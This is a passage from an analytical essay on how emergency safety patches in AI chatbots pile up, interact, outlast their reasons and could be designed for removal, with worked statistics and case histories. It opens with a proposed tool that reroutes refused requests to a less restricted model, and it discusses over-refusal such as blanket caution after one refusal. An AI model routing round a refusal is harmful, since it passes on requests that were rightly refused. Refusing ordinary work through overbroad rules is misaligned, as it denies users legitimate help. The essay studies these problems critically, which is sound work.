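Some organisations may soon automate the switch. One option Talos suggests is software that detects refusals and sends each refused request to a less restricted model under the organisation's own control. Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* explains that a refusal can stall an automated investigation until a human steps in, which gives the attacker time.

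This makes sense for a security team, but the software would also pass on requests that the first model was right to refuse, such as those from a dishonest employee. In an organisation that used it without other controls, a patch would only change which model answered. Talos wants safeguards around such models, but under the organisation's own control, so how much harm moved would depend on how good those safeguards were. The software's logs would at least record every refusal and where the request went next, which is the information that is missing now.

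### People in distress after a refusal

No published study appears to follow people in distress after a chatbot has refused to talk to them. OpenAI's published results on rerouting such conversations are ratings of the chatbot's answers and don't show what the person did next.

After a refusal, someone might call a crisis line or a friend, turn to another chatbot or a harmful forum, or tell no one. The developer can't distinguish these outcomes in its data, since the conversation ends in each case. A fall in conversations about suicide after a stricter patch could therefore mean that fewer people were in danger or that more of them had stopped asking for help.

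Randomly withholding help from suicidal people would be unethical, but researchers could compare people whose messages score just below a classifier's threshold with those who score just above it. The two groups are probably much alike, although the system treats them differently. With consent and clinical support, researchers could survey both groups later to find out how they fared. If those just above the threshold had sought human help more often, the intervention had probably done some good. If more of them had turned to other chatbots, some of the risk had moved there.

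### Errors that fall on particular groups

A safeguard can also reduce harm on average while leaving one group worse off. The best-known evidence concerns a planned filter, not an emergency patch. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined C4, a huge collection of web pages for training language models. C4's creators had removed every page that contained a word from a blocklist. The filter removed about 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those in white-aligned English. Software estimated each page's dialect, so the figures are approximate, but the gap is too large for modest errors to explain.

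*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, also from 2021, reports a related problem. Xu and colleagues tested methods for making a language model produce less toxic text. The methods worked, but they damaged the model's writing more when the prompt was in African American English or mentioned a minority group. Much of this came from the training data, in which text containing the dialect or the group names was labelled toxic more often, so the model learned to avoid both.

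Both studies have a comparison group, which most of the evidence on AI and displacement lacks. They show harm to people who had done nothing wrong, but they don't test whether abusive text moved elsewhere. The models in the second study were also far weaker than current ones, so the size of the effect today is unknown.

Uneven blocking still happens, though. The election filters that Stanusch and colleagues tested in Copilot and Gemini blocked far more in some languages than in others. A developer could check a new patch for this problem by writing each harmless test request in several dialects and languages, then comparing refusals before and after the patch is applied. An overall false-positive rate would hide the problem. If a patch wrongly blocks 1% of requests from most users and 10% from a group that sends one request in 50, the overall rate is still only about 1.2%.

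## How patches accumulate and interact

A false-positive rate of 1% describes only one patch, but a chatbot that has been in public use for a few years may have many restrictions that different teams added after different incidents. Together, these can interfere with legitimate use more than separate tests of each one would suggest. Programmers have long compared this kind of build-up to debt.

### From technical debt to safety debt

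The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison in 1992. His publication list, *Papers, Talks and Position Statements*, traces it to a report on a financial application called WyCash. Releasing hastily written code is like taking out a loan. The product comes out sooner, but programmers lose time working around the code's flaws until they rewrite it, and that lost time is the interest. *Managing Technical Debt* (Allman, 2012) applies the idea to other shortcuts and notes that such debt can be worth taking on. A blocklist, for example, can be worth it because it stops the harm immediately, even if staff then have to handle complaints until someone builds a better filter.

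Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argue in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that machine learning makes this debt harder to see. In well-built ordinary software, a programmer can often change one part without disturbing the rest. A machine learning system mixes its inputs together, so a change to one can alter the effect of all the others. The Google engineers sum this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The same is true of a system prompt, because the model reads each new line together with all the old ones.

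Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser (2018), in *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects*, applied the idea to safety while building software for rescue drones. Their system could fly several drones at once before it could reliably keep them apart. To continue field tests, the team added a temporary rule that flight routes must not overlap. They describe the missing collision avoidance as safety debt, meaning "unfulfilled safety obligations" that a team leaves behind to get a working release out sooner. The rule made the tests safer but left the debt in place, and it prevented flights that working collision avoidance would have allowed.

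*We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (Wallich and Douglas, 2026) defines AI safety debt as the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between a system's actual safety approach and the one it needs. For the homework chatbot with its two-word blocklist, the debt would include the cost of building a filter that recognises requests for drugs. Until the filter is built, the developer has to deal with whatever the blocklist misses, and pupils could be harmed. Wallich and Douglas argue that this debt is harder to manage than ordinary technical debt, partly because closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem and partly because the harm falls largely on people outside the company.

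This definition covers only missing protection. It leaves out excessive restriction, such as a blocklist that stops a pupil from asking how to weed a strawberry bed. A full account of a patch would list both the harmless work it blocks and the harm it misses. Deleting the blocklist would allow the harmless work but let more harm through, whereas a better filter could reduce both problems.

### How small errors add up

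Suppose a harmless request has to pass through n layers, and each layer wrongly blocks a share p of such requests, independently of the others. The share blocked by at least one layer is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If four layers each wrongly block 0.5% of requests, together they wrongly block about 2%. The same calculation gives the chance that a longer session is interrupted at least once.

| Layers, each wrongly blocking 0.5% | One request | Session of 50 requests | Session of 200 requests |
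|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 22% | 63% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 39% | 87% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 63% | 98% |

Four teams could each correctly report that their layer blocks only one harmless request in 200, even though most people who send 50 harmless requests would be blocked at least once.

If four layers each wrongly block 0.5% of requests, the chance that a single request is wrongly blocked is at most 2%. It reaches 2% only if no two layers block the same request, and it stays at 0.5% if all four block exactly the same ones. Real layers probably overlap somewhat, since a word such as "exploit" can trigger a blocklist, a classifier and a refusal the model learned in training. Jordan's tests of Claude Opus 5 can't show how much they overlap, because the model might also have refused some of the prompts that the classifier stopped.

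The assumption that mistakes are independent matters more over a session. A genomics researcher whose connected tools trigger a classifier may be blocked every day, while someone who asks for recipes is never blocked. When mistakes cluster like this, fewer sessions are interrupted than the table shows, but the same people are interrupted repeatedly.

A restriction can also turn one mistake into several. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) quotes a new instruction that requires Claude, after refusing a request for child safety reasons, to treat every later request in that conversation with "extreme caution". This makes sense if someone is rewording a request that Claude was right to refuse. But if Claude misread and refused a teacher's question about how to report abuse, it may also give worse answers to the teacher's next questions.

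### Fixes built on other fixes

Sculley and colleagues describe a problem they call a correction cascade. Instead of retraining a model that almost does the job, an engineer adds a second model that adjusts its output. Another engineer may later add a correction on top of that. Each correction depends on the particular errors of whatever came before it.

Suppose a classifier blocks any request that scores above 50, but it scores requests about gambling too low. After an incident, staff add 30 points to every request that mentions gambling. Months later, they retrain the classifier to recognise harmful gambling requests without the extra points.

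| Request | Old classifier | Old classifier + 30 | Retrained classifier | Retrained classifier + 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How can I get round a betting site's age check? | 40, allowed | 70, blocked | 65, blocked | 95, blocked |
| How do casinos make money? | 10, allowed | 40, allowed | 25, allowed | 55, blocked |

Retraining improved the classifier, widening the gap between the two scores from 30 points to 40. But the system got worse because, with the old fix still in place, it now blocks the question about casinos. Removing the fix before the retraining would have let the harmful request through. Staff therefore have to change the classifier and the fix at the same time, which they can do only if they know the fix exists and why it is there.

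A second fix makes this harder. Suppose pupils had complained about blocked essays, so staff had subtracted 20 points from any request that mentions an essay. If staff later remove the first fix but forget the second, someone who asks how to get round the age check "for an essay" scores 45 and gets an answer. Sculley and colleagues warn that a cascade can end in an "improvement deadlock", where improving any single part makes the whole system worse. They recommend teaching the original model to handle the special cases or building a separate model.

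In the drone project, a new safeguard conflicted with an old one. During a test, a new operator took manual control with the throttle fully down, and the drone fell 30 metres and broke. The team wanted drones to hover in place at the handover, but an existing safety rule required that the operator be able to take control immediately. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser report that the team was still looking for a design that met both requirements. In the meantime, it relied on training operators to check the switch.

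Unrelated changes can also hide a fault. When Claude Code began losing track of its earlier reasoning in 2026, Anthropic at first had trouble reproducing the problem, partly because of an internal experiment with message queues and partly because a change in how the tool displayed the model's thinking suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Neither change was a safety patch, but safety patches add to the changes engineers have to rule out.

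Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten patches that can each be on or off make 1,024 combinations. Sculley and colleagues suggest removing a model's inputs one at a time to see whether performance suffers, which takes fewer tests. The same method could find patches that no longer do anything. But if two patches stop the same harm, each will seem useless while the other is in place. An engineer who deletes both because of those results will bring the harm back, so engineers have to repeat the tests after every removal.

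### When instructions compete

Patches in a system prompt can interact even if nobody built one on top of another, because the model has to follow all of them in the same answer. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave three models between one and 20 instructions at a time, drawn at random from a pool of 22, and used a program to check each answer. Typical instructions were to stay within 50 words, mention a year or reply in JSON format. The table shows the average percentage of instructions each model followed when users asked for advice.

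| Model | 1 instruction | 5 instructions | 16 instructions | 20 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4 | 82.7 | 62.1 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9 | 82.3 | 53.5 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4 | 84.5 | 25.9 | 20.0 |

In one case, GPT-5-mini received eight instructions. Following the one to reply in JSON made it break four others, including one to write entirely in lower case. No error message appeared, so a developer would have noticed only by checking the answer.

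Part of the decline was unavoidable, because 15 of the 231 possible pairs of instructions contradict each other. For example, no answer can have both at most 50 words and at least 150. In about 12% of the remaining pairs, the models failed to follow both instructions together far more often than expected from their results on each one.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, excluded impossible combinations from the main test and still found a steep decline. The study gave 15 models up to 12 instructions at a time. On average, the share of instructions followed fits the formula

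72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

where k is the number of instructions. With eight, the models followed each one about 41% of the time but followed all eight in only 5.7% of answers.

Failures were nearly independent, so the chance of following every instruction is roughly the product of the separate chances. A model that follows each of eight instructions 95% of the time will follow all eight only 66% of the time. At the average rate of 41% per instruction, it would follow all eight about 0.08% of the time. The observed rate was much higher, at 5.7%, probably because the strongest models produced most of the successes. Even GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, followed every instruction in fewer than half of its answers once there were seven. Twelve of the models fell below half with three or fewer. Having the models plan first didn't help, and letting them correct their answers or make five attempts raised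 the number of instructions they could handle by only one or two.

Tests with longer lists of instructions also show compliance falling as instructions are added. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that nearly all models followed instructions distinctly less well when a prompt contained more than 15. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarises several other tests, including one from 2025 in which the best of 20 models followed 68% of 500 instructions to include particular words in a business report. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one rule when there were 80 rules, regardless of how the rules were formatted or whether they were in the system prompt or the user's message.

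Most of these instructions concern the form of the answer and apply every time, whereas a safety patch is often a prohibition that rarely applies. Models may follow prohibitions more reliably. In a 2026 experiment that Kutomanov describes, models had to follow instructions about form while they worked on another task. Harder tasks reduced compliance by 2% to 21%, but barely affected compliance with prohibitions. Vasileva likewise found that models' performance fell most on instructions they had to track throughout an answer, such as keeping to a sentence count, and hardly at all on simple yes-or-no decisions. In a crowded prompt, models may therefore follow a ban on mentioning goblins more reliably than an instruction to weigh the whole conversation before answering.

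An added instruction can also make a model worse at the task itself. In the same 2026 experiment, an instruction about the form of the answer cut one model's score on school maths problems from 93% to 27%.

Checking whether old patches still work can be unreliable too. Kutomanov cites a test with ten instructions in which 65.7% of answers followed all ten according to a judge model, but only 21.3% did according to a program. A developer who relies on a model for this check could be badly misled.

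Tidying the prompt helps some models. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the lists, merge overlapping instructions and state which should take priority when two conflicted. With eight to 20 instructions, the share followed rose by an average of 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sonnet's share did not rise, perhaps because a stronger model can resolve overlaps and conflicts without help.

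### What published system prompts show

Anthropic's archive of system prompts provides some direct evidence of whether restrictions accumulate. Copes read all 29 published versions for *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts* and estimated the length of several.

| Published | Claude model | Estimated length in words |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Opus 3 | 350 |
| November 2024 | Sonnet 3.5 | 4,112 |
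| May 2025 | Opus 4 | 1,706 |
| April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | 3,678 |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 3,350 |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | 3,227 |

The Opus prompt grew about tenfold in under two years, then shrank by 12% between April and July 2026. The peak length is misleading because that version contained two similar sets of instructions, one for chats with images and one for chats without. Length is also a poor measure of the number of patches, since the prompts include product information, recent news and writing advice. But Copes thinks some very specific rules look like fixes for conversations that went wrong. His own instruction files for coding agents grew in the same way, as he added a rule after each mistake, and he calls the result "prompt debt".

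Anthropic does delete such fixes. In *Claude's System Prompt Changes Reveal Anthropic's Priorities*, Breunig (2025) compared the prompts for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. The old prompt had short instructions for known weaknesses, such as counting the letters in a word. The new prompt had none of these instructions, and the new model could count the Rs in "strawberry" without them. Breunig concludes that Anthropic first uses the prompt to correct a model's mistakes and then trains the next model not to make them. This is much like the remedy Sculley and colleagues recommend for correction cascades.

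But new fixes had already appeared. About a month after OpenAI's trouble with flattery, the Claude 4 prompt included an instruction not to open a reply by praising the question. Breunig also found a new instruction to refuse work on code that seems malicious, even if the request itself seems harmless, such as a request to explain the code.

Willison found a similar mix in April 2026. Anthropic had removed instructions against writing gestures between asterisks and using words such as "genuinely", presumably because Opus 4.7 no longer overused them. It had also removed a reminder of who the US president was. It had greatly expanded the section on child safety and added one on disordered eating. If a user shows signs of an eating disorder, Claude must not give specific numbers for diet or exercise anywhere else in the conversation.

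In both comparisons, the deleted lines mostly concerned style, counting or outdated facts, while the safety passages grew. That could mean safety restrictions are harder to remove, but Breunig and Willison picked out the changes that interested them and did not count every line. Willison's *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (2026) turns the archive into a dated history of when each line appeared and disappeared, so someone could sort all the lines by purpose and measure how long each kind lasted.

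Even that would cover only part of what the model reads. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Breunig put the full Claude 4 prompt, including tool instructions, at about 23,000 tokens. That is perhaps 17,000 words, or ten times the length Copes gives for the published Opus 4 prompt.

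Claude Code's system prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169 in September 2025, according to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025). Anthropic announced a much larger cut in July 2026. According to its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, the company had removed over 80% of the prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5 and measured no loss on its coding tests. Staff had found conflicting instructions within single requests, such as one to leave documentation "as appropriate" and another not to add comments.

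This is good evidence that a prompt can contain a lot of text that a newer model doesn't need. It is weaker evidence about safety instructions, because a coding test can't show whether a deleted line was still preventing a rare harm. Before deleting a safety line, a developer would need to retest the incident that prompted it.

### When overlapping layers are worth their errors

Safety engineers often make layers overlap on purpose, so that one catches what another misses. In cities, the drone project required at least two independent ways of locating each drone. If their results differed, the software used the shorter estimate of the distance between drones. This rule would sometimes cause false alarms, but those are much better than collisions.

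Adding layers increases false positives, but it also reduces misses. If each layer independently misses 10% of harmful requests, two layers together miss 1% and four miss 0.01%. Each new layer catches fewer additional harmful requests than the last, but wrongly blocks nearly as many additional harmless ones. The table assumes a million requests, ten of them harmful, and layers that each wrongly block 0.5% of harmless requests.

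| Layer added | Extra harmful requests caught | Extra harmless requests blocked | Mistaken blocks per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 5,000 | 560 |
| Second | 0.9 | 4,975 | 5,500 |
| Third | 0.09 | 4,950 | 55,000 |
| Fourth | 0.009 | 4,925 | 550,000 |

As with a stricter threshold, whether another layer is worth this depends on how much harm a single miss could do.

The table also overstates how much the later layers add, because real layers miss some of the same attacks. An attack in a language that the developer rarely tests may get past the blocklist, the classifier and the model. Sculley and colleagues note that combined models often work well because their errors are uncorrelated, and that improving one model can make the combination worse if its remaining errors become more like the others'. Two classifiers trained on the same reported attacks may therefore protect little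 better than one. A limit on how many requests an account can send is more likely to add protection, since it doesn't depend on recognising harmful text.

A system can also require layers to agree before it blocks a request. If two of the layers in the table had to agree, they would block about 25 harmless requests in a million, compared with nearly 10,000 when either can block alone. But they would miss 19% of harmful requests instead of 1%. Anthropic's two-stage classifiers reduce this problem by making the first stage very sensitive and leaving the decision to the second.

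An emergency patch usually starts out useful, because the developer aims it at an attack that every other layer of defense has just missed. Suppose it catches 99% of those attacks. If the developer later trains the model to refuse 95% of them by itself, the patch is needed to stop only about 5% of them, but its filter still flags as many harmless requests as it did at first.

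## Why patches outlast their reasons

Developers don't always delete a filter that stops little harm and flags harmless requests, even though deleting it is easy. Some have loosened a patch within days, while others have left one in place for years. The table lists the known lifetimes of patches from the earlier cases, including Gemini's limit on election questions, although that was partly a planned precaution.

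| Patch | Start | Loosened or removed | Reason given for keeping or changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ape labels in Google Photos | Mid-2015 | Still in place in May 2023 | Benefit too small for the risk |
| Bing chat turn limit | 17 February 2023 | Loosened after four days, then in stages until 2024 | Users wanted longer chats; engineering progress |
| "Jonathan Turley" in ChatGPT | 2023 | Still in place in April 2025 | None |
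| "David Mayer" in ChatGPT | Unknown | Removed by 3 December 2024 | A tool had flagged the name by mistake |
| Gemini's images of people | 22 February 2024 | Partly restored from August 2024 | Technical improvements |
| Blocked terms in Copilot Designer | March 2024 | Still in place on 11 March 2024, then unknown | None |
| Gemini's worldwide election limit | March 2024 | Still in place in March 2025, gone from Gemini by June 2026 | None announced by early 2025 |
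| Grok's surname instructions | July 2025 | Tightened later; removal unknown | Waiting for a fix to the model |
| Fable 5's cyber patch | 1 July 2026 | Safeguards loosened on 1 September and 9 November 2026 | Customer feedback; more precise classifiers |

These dates can't give an average lifetime, because the table contains only patches that outsiders noticed or companies announced. Several entries also end at the last known test rather than at the patch's removal. Statisticians can allow for unfinished lifetimes, as they do for patients still alive at the end of a medical trial, but they can't correct for patches that nobody recorded.

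The resulting bias can be large. If a company added a patch every week and removed it a week later, and also added one patch a year that stayed for ten years, the average patch would last about 11 weeks. But a reporter who listed the patches in force on a given day would find one short-lived patch and ten long-lived ones, with an average lifetime of about nine years. Company announcements may create a bias in the opposite direction, since a company has more reason to publicise a restriction it has loosened than one it has kept.

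Good intentions at the start don't explain why some patches are lifted and others stay. When Microsoft capped Bing's chats, it said it would explore raising the limits, and it soon raised them. In 2015 a Google executive also promised "longer-term fixes", including better recognition of dark-skinned faces, according to PetaPixel. Eight years later, the ape labels were still turned off.

### Unequal blame

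Google has defended the block as a deliberate choice. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) describes a test with 44 images in which Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. A company spokesman said that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, speculated that Google could now tell apes from people but didn't want to risk its reputation on it.

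Apple's photo app had the same gap, although the article describes no similar mislabelling by Apple. The company declined to comment. If it turned the labels off on purpose, it probably wanted to avoid an embarrassment like Google's. In that case, one company's incident would have led to a lasting restriction at another.

Someone who removes a patch can be blamed for a single visible incident, while keeping it harms many users slightly. As an invented example, suppose a patch wrongly blocks 100,000 harmless requests a year and each block wastes two minutes. Removing it would save users about 3,300 hours a year but carry a 1% chance of an incident as bad for them as losing 50,000 hours. The manager who approves the removal would gain one point of reputation for the saved time but lose 500 if an incident occurred.

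| | Gain from removal | Loss if an incident follows | Expected loss at a 1% chance | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 3,300 hours | 50,000 hours | 500 hours | 2,800 hours gained |
| Manager | 1 point | 500 points | 5 points | 4 points lost |

Removing a patch benefits users if the chance of an incident is below about 7%, but it benefits the manager only if the chance is below 0.2%. Between those figures, a self-interested manager will keep a patch that users would be better off without.

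Political scientists have studied the same imbalance in government. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Psychologists have found a related bias against actions that might do harm. In experiments that Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron published in 1990, many people were reluctant to vaccinate a hypothetical child even when the vaccine was less likely to kill the child than the disease was. Removing a patch is also an action, while keeping it requires no decision. Neither work covers software companies, so they make the explanation plausible but don't show how much of a patch's lifetime it accounts for.

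Fear of blame doesn't always keep a patch in place. Microsoft raised Bing's turn limit just after a week of mocking headlines about the chatbot. Its testers knew they were using an unfinished product, and the increase from five turns to six was small and easy to reverse. Google would have found a second gorilla label much harder to excuse.

Blame also doesn't explain well why companies that face similar criticism act differently. Google cited the 2024 elections when it limited election questions, but after they had passed, Android Authority's *Censorship* (2025) still listed politics among the subjects Gemini wouldn't discuss on 12 March 2025. ATL FM News, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, noted that many AI companies had adopted similar temporary measures and that Google now appeared to be an outlier. Any of these companies could have been embarrassed by a wrong answer about politics. Google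 may have felt it had more to lose, or perhaps nobody there had the job of ending the restriction.

### What a blocked request can't reveal

Even a manager who wanted to judge a patch fairly would lack much of the evidence. A developer can privately run a blocked request through the model and read the answer, but can't observe what the user would have done with it, just as a bank that turns down a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Bing's turn limit prevented even this private test, because users never typed a sixth question.

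A year without incidents is weak evidence about whether a patch is still needed. If a filter blocks every request for a certain exploit and no incident follows, attackers may have kept trying and failed, or they may have lost interest long ago. The number of blocked requests helps only if it falls to zero, because a filter that triggers every day might be stopping criminals or only students.

Demand for a blocked function is also hard to measure, because people stop trying to use it. The New York Times found a 2019 post on Apple's support forum from an iPhone user whose software couldn't find monkeys in their photos. A lack of similar complaints could mean that few people cared or that most had given up.

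Google could have partly avoided this problem by testing the hidden labels on photos of people and counting the mistakes. It may have done so, but The New York Times reports that the company never let users judge its efforts to improve the technology. The reporters found one indirect clue in Google Lens, a tool that searches the web using a picture. It wouldn't name a gorilla, but it offered photos of other gorillas as visual matches, which suggests that the software recognised the animal but doesn't show how often it would mistake a person for one.

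Even a good private test has limits when the error is rare. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n photos is

(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If a test on 100,000 photos of people produced no mistakes, the error rate could therefore still be 3 in 100,000, or 30,000 insulting labels per billion photos. Ruling out a rate above one in a billion would take about three billion photos without a mistake. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who worked with the Photos team after the incident, told the newspaper that with billions of users, even a one-in-a-billion glitch will surface.

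Microsoft's gradual approach produced better evidence. Each time the company raised the turn limit, it could see how the chatbot behaved in slightly longer conversations before allowing longer ones. It could hardly have learned this with the original cap in place, since by its own account internal testing would not typically turn up such long sessions.

### Stopgaps that nobody comes back for

Some patches may last because no one is responsible for them. No figures on this have been published for safety patches, but there are some for shortcuts in ordinary code. Programmers often admit to these shortcuts in comments such as "HACK: temporary workaround", which researchers can trace through a project's version history. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) traced them in 477 projects, 159 of each type in the table.

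| Type of project | Median lifetime of an admitted shortcut | Shortcuts removed | First shortcut in a file removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses large language models | 553 days | 49.1% | 4.2% |
| Other machine learning | 401 days | 53.9% | 2.8% |
| Other software | 776 days | 55.8% | 4.2% |

Programmers eventually removed about half of the shortcuts, but hardly ever the first one in a file. Selvanayagam and colleagues think this is because later design decisions come to depend on the early ones, which then take too much work to revisit. A safety patch can become just as hard to remove once staff have built other corrections on top of it.

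These figures are rough. The researchers read 377 of the comments their software had flagged in the language-model projects, and 44% contained no admission of a shortcut. One of the timings also looks impossible. A typical file in those projects went 1,144 days before its first shortcut, but the projects were supposed to date from November 2022 at the earliest, about 1,100 days before data collection ended.

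According to *Wait For It* (2019), a 2017 study found much shorter median lifetimes, between 18 and 172 days. Programmers in that study removed most of the shortcuts, often ones they had added themselves. That might suggest that shortcuts last longer once their authors have moved on.

*Does it matter who pays back Technical Debt?* (2021) tested this idea more directly and found little support for it. Problems lasted about as long whether the person who introduced them or someone else fixed them. But both groups appear to include only problems that somebody eventually fixed. A missing owner would matter most for the ones that nobody fixed, and the comparison can't show how common those are.

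How long a problem lasts also depends on its type. *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types* (2021) found that programmers fixed admitted defects relatively fast but were slow to add missing documentation, a delay it attributes to low priority. A defect makes a program malfunction, so someone soon complains to the people who can fix it. A patch that blocks too much is more like missing documentation, because the product keeps running and the staff who maintain it may never notice the loss.

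Writing down when a stopgap should end isn't enough if nobody checks. Selvanayagam and colleagues found code comments with removal conditions, such as "TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated", where accelerate is a software library. They also found reminders still in the code after someone had finished the work.

Among the AI patches, the "David Mayer" block best fits this explanation. OpenAI removed it within days of the first news reports, so removal was easy and the company evidently saw little danger in it. Probably nobody had looked at the entry before then. Google's block on ape labels doesn't fit, because the company knew about it and chose to keep it.

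### Settlements, agreements and laws

A company may also have promised an outside party that it will keep a restriction. OpenAI, for example, agreed in a 2023 settlement with Brian Hood to filter out false statements about him, so it can't safely drop the filter just because a newer model no longer makes them.

Laws can turn one company's emergency measure into a duty for a whole industry. In October 2024 Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, was sued over a teenage boy's suicide and announced several new measures, including a notice to users who had chatted for an hour. A year later California passed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires companies to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, and to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm.

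A company that finds a better way to protect teenagers in long conversations would still have to show the reminder. But the law also stops a company from quietly dropping a useful protection after the news coverage ends. Whether this lock-in does harm depends on how specific the rule is. A company can update a protocol as the technology improves, but a three-hour interval stays the same until legislators amend it.

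The agreement that ended Fable 5's suspension was much looser. In June 2026 Anthropic promised to give the US government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to share any new safeguards it built in response to serious jailbreaks so that others could test them. These commitments did not require it to keep the new classifier, and Anthropic loosened its cyber safeguards two months later. The company did say such rules should become binding regulation. In its draft plan for the most severe jailbreaks, it also promises to begin adding protections immediately, but makes no similar promise about when to remove them.

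One restriction from that crisis outlasted the government's order. The export controls on Mythos 5 ended on 30 June, but in September the model's successor was still available only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones. No published rule seems to have required this limit, so an informal understanding may be enough to prolong a restriction.

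### When keeping a patch is reasonable

A patch that has lasted for years isn't necessarily a mistake. Let B be the yearly benefit of removing it, p the yearly chance that removal leads to an incident, and L the harm such an incident would do. On these terms, keeping the patch is right as long as

p × L > B

For the ape labels, B is small and L is large, and Mitchell supported removing the gorilla label "at least for a while". There is also some evidence that p did not quickly fall to zero. The New York Times reports that years after the Photos incident, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests, though Google fixed the fault before users had access to the product.

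The case for waiting to remove a patch is stronger when an error would be irreversible. Google could switch a restored label off again within hours, but it couldn't take back an insult, and nobody can undo a death. Anthropic makes this argument for Fable 5's biology restriction. That restriction was a planned safeguard, but the same reasoning would apply to a patch against the same threat. The company's tests found that the model could significantly help someone trying to build a biological weapon. Such work is also hard to separate from medicine. For example, scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

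Waiting is most valuable when the developer learns something in the meantime. Anthropic, for example, used the wait to build its narrower biology classifier. A developer who keeps a patch for years without testing it can't tell whether p has fallen. The inequality that first justified the patch may no longer hold, because the model has improved or more people now need what the patch blocks.

### What gets patches removed

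Companies have changed patches fastest when users complained. Microsoft's turn limit drew a backlash on social media, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, and the company first raised it within the week. Anthropic apologised for Fable 5's hidden restriction a day after the launch and agreed to make it visible. In both cases the people affected knew what they had lost and were used to posting about technology. A person whose photo search returns nothing may not realise that a restriction is the cause.

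Competition seems to matter mainly when people choose a product partly for the function that the patch blocks. Programmers who pay for a coding model can easily move to another, and Anthropic said Fable 5.1 was meant partly to address customer feedback on its safeguards. Few people choose a photo app because it can find gorillas. Amazon's app returned results for that search in 2023, though it mixed in other animals, and this apparently put no pressure on Google or Apple. Google also didn't quickly change Gemini, even though rivals were willing to discuss politics.

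Better technology lets a company loosen a restriction with less added risk. Google's *New in Gemini* announced that Gemini would again generate images of people, using a new image model, Imagen 3, and cited technical improvements. Google first released an early version to paying subscribers, in English only. Anthropic attributed the drop in cyber blocks with Fable 5.1 partly to more precise safeguards.

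A new model may also change who gets the blame and the credit. A manager who would gain almost nothing from deleting an old filter can present fewer blocks as an improvement in the new product. This may be one reason Google restored images of people alongside Imagen 3, and Anthropic loosened its cyber safeguards with Fable 5.1 and again with 5.2. Anthropic did narrow its biology restriction in August without a new release, but it had told users at launch that the restriction was deliberately broad, so narrowing it didn't mean admitting a mistake.

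## Designing patches that can be removed

A developer can remove an old patch without waiting for a new model. Staff can plan a patch's removal on the day they install it, while they still remember the incident and before anyone has built other fixes on top of it.

### What to write down on the first day

A removable patch needs a narrow description of the harm, such as "The chatbot tells a pupil where to buy cannabis." Staff can test for this and may one day stop seeing it. "Unsafe answers about drugs" is too broad, because some answer about drugs will always worry someone. A narrow description also keeps the patch from growing, since a colleague who wants to block another subject has to give separate reasons.

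The patch also needs an owner with the authority to remove it. Ownership should come with a job rather than belong to a named person, because people leave. Whoever approves a removal risks far more blame than credit, so senior staff could agree in advance on the test that decides whether the patch stays. The owner would then be carrying out a shared decision.

A patch should have both a review date, so that someone looks at it again, and a retirement condition, so that the reviewer knows what would justify removing it. Setting only a date makes it easy to renew the patch automatically, while nobody may ever check a condition that has no date. In July 2026 Anthropic came close to stating a condition for one of Fable 5's planned restrictions. It expected to block exploit writing and break-in tests "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors". Better access controls are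 the right kind of condition, but an outsider can't tell when they have become good enough.

Wallich and Douglas propose recording safety debt on debt cards. The card below adapts the idea to an emergency patch, the homework chatbot's block on the word "weed". It includes a line for harmless work that the patch blocks, which their definition of safety debt doesn't cover.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
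| Harm | The chatbot tells a pupil where to buy cannabis |
| Incident | On 2 March it named a street near the pupil's school |
| Restriction | Refuse any request containing the whole word "weed" |
| Harm it still misses | Requests that say "cannabis" or use other slang |
| Harmless work it blocks | Gardening questions, among others; the log will show how many |
| Lasting fix | Train the chatbot to recognise attempts to buy drugs |
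| Owner | Head of product safety |
| Review date | 2 June, then every three months |
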